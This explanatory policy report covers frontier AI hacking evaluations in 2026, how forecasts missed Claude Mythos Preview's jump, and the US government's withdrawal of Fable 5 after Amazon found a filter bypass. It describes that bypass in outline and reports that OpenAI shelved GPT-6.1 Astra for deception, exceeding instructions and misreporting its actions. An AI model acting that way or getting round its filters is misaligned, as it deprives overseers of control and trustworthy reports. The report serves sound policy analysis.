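People disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because they were discussing different versions of it. The UK institute AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published similar results for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

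However, AISI had tested an early version. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. A newer version tested by AISI also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The table's scores for expert-level tasks come from dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

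| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | No comparable figure |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | None | None | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, luck alone would put the newer version of Mythos Preview this far ahead on The Last Ones nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, and luck is less likely to explain both results, so the gain is probably real.

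AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. Testing every six months could easily miss such a change. For a few weeks, AISI's published results described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners already had.

The tests themselves caused the rest of the confusion, because many had become saturated, meaning the best models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from professional competitions, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do, so another model with the same score might be much better.

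A test that is too easy can hide progress. Suppose a model's score follows the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for exams, and reaches 50% when the model's ability equals the test's difficulty. On a test that matches the model's starting ability, a gain of two units of ability raises the score from 50% to 88%. On a test three units easier, the same gain raises it from 95% to 99%. If the easier test has 35 challenges, the model solves only about one and a half more, a difference that luck could easily produce.

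The highest possible score on a test can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a newer test, uses 898 real vulnerabilities, but its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score.

ExploitGym and another new test, ExploitBench, helped to settle the argument in June because they were hard enough to separate the leading models. By 1 September, however, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who saw only the first score would have overestimated the model's skill with unfamiliar flaws. The lower score is still not reassuring, because Astra found two previously unknown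 vulnerabilities during the test and used them in an attack.

### What a seven-month jump does to lead time

In the earlier example, with the alert set at four-hour hacking tasks, the developer has nine months to respond if time horizons double every eight months, and 2.4 months if they double every 4.7 months. If a model passes the alert level on schedule but the next release is ahead of the trend, the dangerous ability arrives sooner, and the developer loses one month of response time for each month the release is ahead.

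| Months ahead of trend | Example from Epoch AI's estimates | Lead time, doubling every 8 months | Lead time, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model on the trend | 9 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, or the low end for Mythos Preview | 6 months | 0.6 months too late |
| 7 | Mythos Preview, best estimate | 2 months | 4.6 months too late |
| 13 | High end for Mythos Preview | 4 months too late | 10.6 months too late |

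At the slower rate, a jump like Mythos Preview's leaves two months to respond, which might be enough for a browser maker. At the faster rate, the warning could come as late as 4.6 months after the dangerous ability first exists. Even a jump the size of GPT-5.5's would use up the whole lead time.

These figures are rough, because Epoch AI measured its seven months on an index, not in time horizons, and the two may not move together. Timing also matters, because a jump that happens before a model reaches the alert level brings the alert and the danger forward by the same amount and leaves the lead time unchanged. If a jump is large enough to pass the alert and danger levels at once, there is no warning, as in Barnett and Thiergart's worst case.

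A developer could widen the buffer to allow for such jumps. At the faster rate, seven months is about 1.5 doublings, so to keep 2.4 months of lead time, the developer would have to set the alert at tasks of about 1.4 hours instead of four. Many more harmless models would then trigger the alert. Monthly testing would also help, but a seven-month jump at the faster rate would still leave only about 12 days of lead time. A developer that wanted several months to respond would therefore need both a wider buffer and more frequent tests.

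### The debate over sudden emergence

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in capability well before Mythos Preview. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

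A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model earns credit for a long sum only when every digit is right, its score doesn't show small improvements, and then it jumps when the model starts getting whole answers right. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for the same answers, progress looked much smoother.

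A long cyberattack resembles the long sum. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90%, it finishes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. An improvement of eight percentage points at each step therefore turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds about half the time.

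AISI's results for The Last Ones show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. The early version of Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times. If only finished attacks are counted, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Partial scores are better indicators because they can show progress before a model finishes an attack. The jump still matters, because the victim loses control of the network only when the attacker completes the last steps.

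A larger jump followed later in the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but two later OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. One of those runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The paper adds that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

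Going from no successes to all successes looks abrupt, again partly because of the scoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Astra's average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. The first two gains may look small because the older model was already near the top of the scale, but evasion had plenty of room for improvement. So the new model was much better at completing whole attacks on AISI's undefended network even though it was barely better at evasion. A test with active defenders might have shown a smaller jump.

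### Predicting the next model

Since 2025 some researchers have tried to forecast general ability instead of success on single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into one scale. Its statistical method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different papers. A model doesn't have to take every test to be placed on the scale, and a saturated test counts for less because it can no longer separate the best models.

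Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It then split its best models by date into an earlier and a later group and compared how fast ability rose in each. Progress in the later period, up to Mythos Preview, was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as in the earlier period, depending on the dividing date. Anthropic also repeated the analysis for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

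The wide range comes partly from a shortage of hard tests. Most of the tests in the collection were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the scale uncertain. Anthropic's greatest worry was that another reasonable choice of tests could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* likewise found that some results were compatible with the model being either exactly on the trend or several months ahead of it.

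Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview but been about right for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards. According to a statement by Anthropic quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, ability had been rising by about 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only one point above it, well within the margin of error.

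*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from a one-off increase in computation, because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus models. If so, later progress may slow down again. Anthropic attributes the model's gains to specific advances by human researchers, and says that earlier AI models did not contribute significantly to those advances. Both explanations could be right. In either case, outsiders could not have known from published scores alone that the jump was coming, but people inside the company knew how large the new model was and what their colleagues had discovered. A forecast based on what goes into a model, as Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity calls for, might have done better than one based on dates.

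Later evidence on whether the jump was temporary is mixed. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI. This looks like a return to slower progress, although two months is a short time and scores may also have been nearing the maximum. AISI's latest results suggest that progress is still fast. According to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", so even people who design these tests and follow the trends closely misjudged how soon a model would solve one.

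These methods can therefore give a reasonable idea of how capable the average model will be in six months. They are much less reliable for a model that breaks the trend, which matters most for warning because it is the most likely to use up the buffer.

### Was Mythos a surprise?

Mythos Preview did better on tests of exploit development than the trend predicted. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval puts it three months ahead, and on the best estimate, a forecaster would have expected a model this good in about November 2026. For several weeks, the available results made the model look roughly equal to GPT-5.5. Researchers could estimate its lead with any confidence only after harder tests came out and AISI had examined the newer version. Nobody has shown that there was a jump in the ability to find flaws.

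However, a seven-month error is not large for a trend whose estimated doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7 over one winter. Governments had good reason to expect models of this kind within a year or so. A government that had started preparing for November would have been only half ready in April, but it would have had plans it could speed up.

By that standard, policymakers were more surprised than the evidence justified. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June, more than two months after Anthropic's announcement, that advanced AI would pose a greater risk than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their advice that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". AISI's internal estimate had already pointed to that conclusion in February.

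Mythos Preview was therefore a strategic surprise as well as a forecasting error, because many of the people who had to respond were unprepared despite earlier signs. Anthropic was less exposed than most, since it had tested the model before release and could restrict access to it. Better tests would have shown the size of the jump sooner, perhaps by several weeks, but governments would still have lacked the plans they could have started making based on the slower trend.

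## Whether warnings lead to action

In November 1950, American commanders in Korea received a warning but kept advancing. Researchers who study conflict prevention call the failure or delay in acting on a warning the warning-response gap. In its handling of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, the US government took eight weeks to respond to the first warning, but forced two models off the market within a day or so of the second.

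### Grading a warning

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades three parts of a warning about a surprise attack separately: whether analysts understood the threat correctly and in time (the analytical part), whether their warning reached people who could act (the process part), and whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do (the political part). Each part gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. Most studies of surprise attacks simply call the warning a success or a failure. Ikani argues that a single label hides which part broke down, so reformers may repair the wrong one.

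A warning can count as a success even if leaders don't prevent the event. US intelligence agencies gave detailed warning that Russia could invade Ukraine in February 2022, and the Biden administration accepted it. Ikani counts that as a success even though the invasion went ahead. Her three main cases had more mixed results.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
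| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, better analysis would not have helped, because intelligence agencies already knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent phoned the committee that September, and the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. The employee who later took his call doubted that he worked for the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month.

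### Why people hesitate to act on a warning

Leaders often discount a warning because they distrust its source. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their EU colleagues about Russia before 2014, but other officials saw them as hawks and dismissed their concerns. An AI company has a similar problem when it warns about its own product, because the warning also advertises the product. Anthropic had a further disadvantage in Washington. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation.

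Acting on a warning also has immediate drawbacks, while the benefit is uncertain. Israel's leaders were reluctant to mobilise in 1973 partly because mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Governments can also overlook a warning when they are focused on other priorities. Before September 2001 the US government had built its security policy around missile defence, and Ikani argues that this made it less receptive to warnings about terrorists.

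Leaders who believe a warning may still disagree about who should act or how. The Obama administration was receptive to the warnings about Russia in 2016, but a Senate committee found that officials debated their options without truly choosing one. They also treated the hacking and Russia's wider aims as separate issues. A warning can lose most of its value during such a delay.

### From the April release to the June order

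Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company shared the model with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. They knew which flaws the model had found in their products and could fix them without anyone's permission.

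US officials knew about the model too. Anthropic said it was in continuing discussions with them about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), published later that month, also says the company briefed the government. But a dispute had made it hard for federal agencies to use the model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work.

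The White House spent the spring arguing about whether to change this policy or write a new one. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) describes two days in early May. News broke of a draft order requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett then compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, and by that evening the chief of staff had backed away from it.

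President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early access to models. Anthropic released its next models on 9 June, before either deadline.

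Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic knew that the filters were imperfect. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expected any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and expensive enough for the company to catch people using them.

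*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times about the launch and that the government did not object. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Security officials had begun to distrust Anthropic over its list of organisations with access to Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

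If both accounts are right, part of the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models while the company believed it had no objection.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

The government learned in a phone call about the problem that led to the withdrawal. While testing Fable 5, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, which could have changed the filters or suspended the model.

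On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

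The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic and the government disagree about much of what led to the order.

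| Point in dispute | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade it to withdraw the model |
| Seriousness | The technique was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws | It gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, and no other model had reached Mythos's level |
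| What the company should have done | One narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use | If it had fixed the problem or paused access, the order would never have followed |

The company's side of the table comes partly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release and was overconfident.

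The two sides also disagree about China. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune (2026). But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a global telecoms company, and that it quickly did. Both statements could be true if officials made the request without explaining their concern about China.

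Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all the models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. However, Anthropic ran those tests and gave Moussouris the report. Officials also had intelligence about possible attackers that nobody outside the government could assess.

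Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

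Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. This outcome fits both accounts, because Anthropic fixed the bypass, as officials had demanded, but the fix blocked something people could already do with weaker models.

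### How the Mythos warnings score

Anthropic's announcement in April and Amazon's report in June were separate warnings, and on the public record they earn different grades under Ikani's scheme.

| Part | April: Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws | June: a user can bypass Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Near success. Anthropic recognised the danger before release, although the size of the jump was uncertain | Moderate. Amazon found a real bypass, but officials probably overestimated what it added |
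| Process | Moderate. Officials and large software makers heard early, but many other organisations had to wait | Moderate. The report reached a cabinet member quickly, but Anthropic received few details of the government's concern |
| Political response | Moderate. The White House acted, but only after weeks of reversals | Hard to place. Officials acted at once, and apparently went further than the evidence required |

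Ikani gives lower political grades to leaders who do too little or act too late, so her scheme has no obvious grade for an excessive response. But she also requires leaders to accept or dismiss a warning on its substance. It is hard to be sure that officials judged the warning that way in June, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months and officials imposed the controls before reviewing the evidence with the company.

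The slow response in the spring probably made the June response harsher. Officials had spent eight weeks debating whether to review models at all, so when Jassy called, they had no agreed test for a bypass and no milder order ready.

### Whether Washington blinded itself

Bailey argues that the government was caught off guard partly because of a "self-inflicted blind spot". He writes that a company can hardly give officials a clear picture of what is coming when they have formally labelled the company a national-security risk. He also blames a lack of technical capacity. The president had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office, and by May 2026 the administration was hurrying to sign testing agreements with more companies.

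Officials had information about Anthropic's models despite the dispute. Anthropic briefed them on Mythos Preview, coordinated its release with security agencies and sent them its list of partners. US government testers also helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The dispute limited agencies' use of this information more than their access to it, because they had orders not to use Anthropic's models. The reversals of May can't be explained by ignorance either. Officials knew about Mythos but disagreed over whether regulation would slow American companies down.

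Others emphasise that the restricted release gave defenders time. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, which would have been a long lead. GPT-5.5 came close to the restricted model within weeks, though open-weight models took about five months. Mozilla made a record number of security fixes in April, which is good evidence that at least one partner used the time well.

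Both claims can be true because they concern different groups of defenders. A browser maker on Anthropic's list could start work before the public announcement. A rural hospital or community bank depended more on the government. The government had until 2 July, more than halfway through the five months, to help such organisations get better security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

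The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defence. Approved American organisations got it back after two weeks, but many foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners may have been able to go back to older ones in the meantime.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it kept to the actions a user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done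 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The decision shows how a company can respond to bad results from its own tests. It is not evidence that capability thresholds work, because these were alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, not dangerous-capability evaluations.

OpenAI had few of the problems that held up the response to Mythos. The people who ran the tests worked for the people who could cancel the release, so nobody had to brief another organisation or find a law that applied. The danger was also easy to believe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, had cited the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of growing risk, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did could plausibly cause another such incident. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security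 concerns* (2026) describes the delay as the latest step in the company's effort to slow the technology's advance.

OpenAI still gave up a new product. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit for that but thinks a private company should not decide whether to release such a model. If OpenAI had been short of money or afraid of losing customers to a rival, the same managers could have looked at the same results and released it.

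### What companies have to report before release

The main US rules do not explicitly require a company to tell the government, before release, that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closest to an early-warning channel. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. If those partners get the model well before the public does, officials will have more than 30 days to prepare for its general release. But taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. The scheme also covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

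The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

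California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A high test score alone does not count as an incident, because the reporting rule mainly covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone.

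SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, but they can wait until the day of release. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. One of these could reveal a crossed threshold before release if it happened to be due in time.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

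| Channel | What the company provides | When | Must it report a crossed threshold before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | No, because taking part is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments | Within 15 days of an incident, and by the day of release | Not explicitly |
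| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports and a published safety framework | Within 72 hours of an incident | Not under its incident rules |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards | Before broad release | Only by its own promise |

In practice, companies have had strong reasons to involve the government since June. On the day Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the government had in effect created a licensing regime. A company that wants to stay out of trouble will probably report more than the law requires, but it has to guess what officials want to know.

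### Fixed responses and discretion

Supporters of tripwires want everyone to agree on a response before the warning arrives. The June episode gives them a good argument, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the same bypass mattered and had no agreed standard for judging it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The group would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover.

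Even this scale might not have settled the argument. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique worked only for a narrow task. It might score high on the other two, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The companies would still need a rule for combining the scores, and the government would have to accept it.

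Fixed rules also cover only the dangers their authors thought of, and someone had to use judgement in two cases that such rules would have missed. The benchmark in the June order measures how well a model can hack, whereas Amazon's report was about how well Fable 5's filters worked. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and a policy based only on capability thresholds would have given the company no reason to do so.

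Officials can use discretion to punish a company they dislike, and a company can use it to excuse a release it wants to make. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that some observers would call the June order retaliation. But he thinks that even if the government's technical case was sound, the government needed a trusted process for checking Amazon's claim and a remedy in proportion to the problem.

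Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers. Critics usually object that industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it. He replies that the existing system is more exposed to both, since one company's unchecked claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He would also protect the agency against capture, fund it properly and work towards having allied countries accept each other's reviews.

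New powers would help because the existing ones are poorly suited to the task. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to the Commerce Department calling the June order an apparently significant new use of export controls. A basic difficulty, according to a legal analysis Rasser cites, is that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June.

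The June episode suggests what the intermediate options could be. The government might first have given Anthropic a few days to block Amazon's technique. If the company had refused or failed, officials could have required it to send a wider range of programming requests to the weaker model, which would have annoyed many users but kept Fable 5 running. They could next have limited the model to approved organisations, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. A full withdrawal would have been the last resort, although officials might reasonably go straight to it if criminals were already using a universal jailbreak.

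The milder steps suit fixed rules because officials can easily reverse them. A company could agree in advance to block any confirmed bypass within a set time, even if it thought the bypass was unimportant. A full withdrawal affects far more people and depends on facts nobody can list beforehand, so it needs a named official with the authority to decide and a duty to explain the decision. An administration hostile to a company could still start with the harshest step. But if the law had required officials to show Anthropic their evidence within a day or two, the two sides could have started examining the bypass that weekend, and the company would at least have known what it had to fix.
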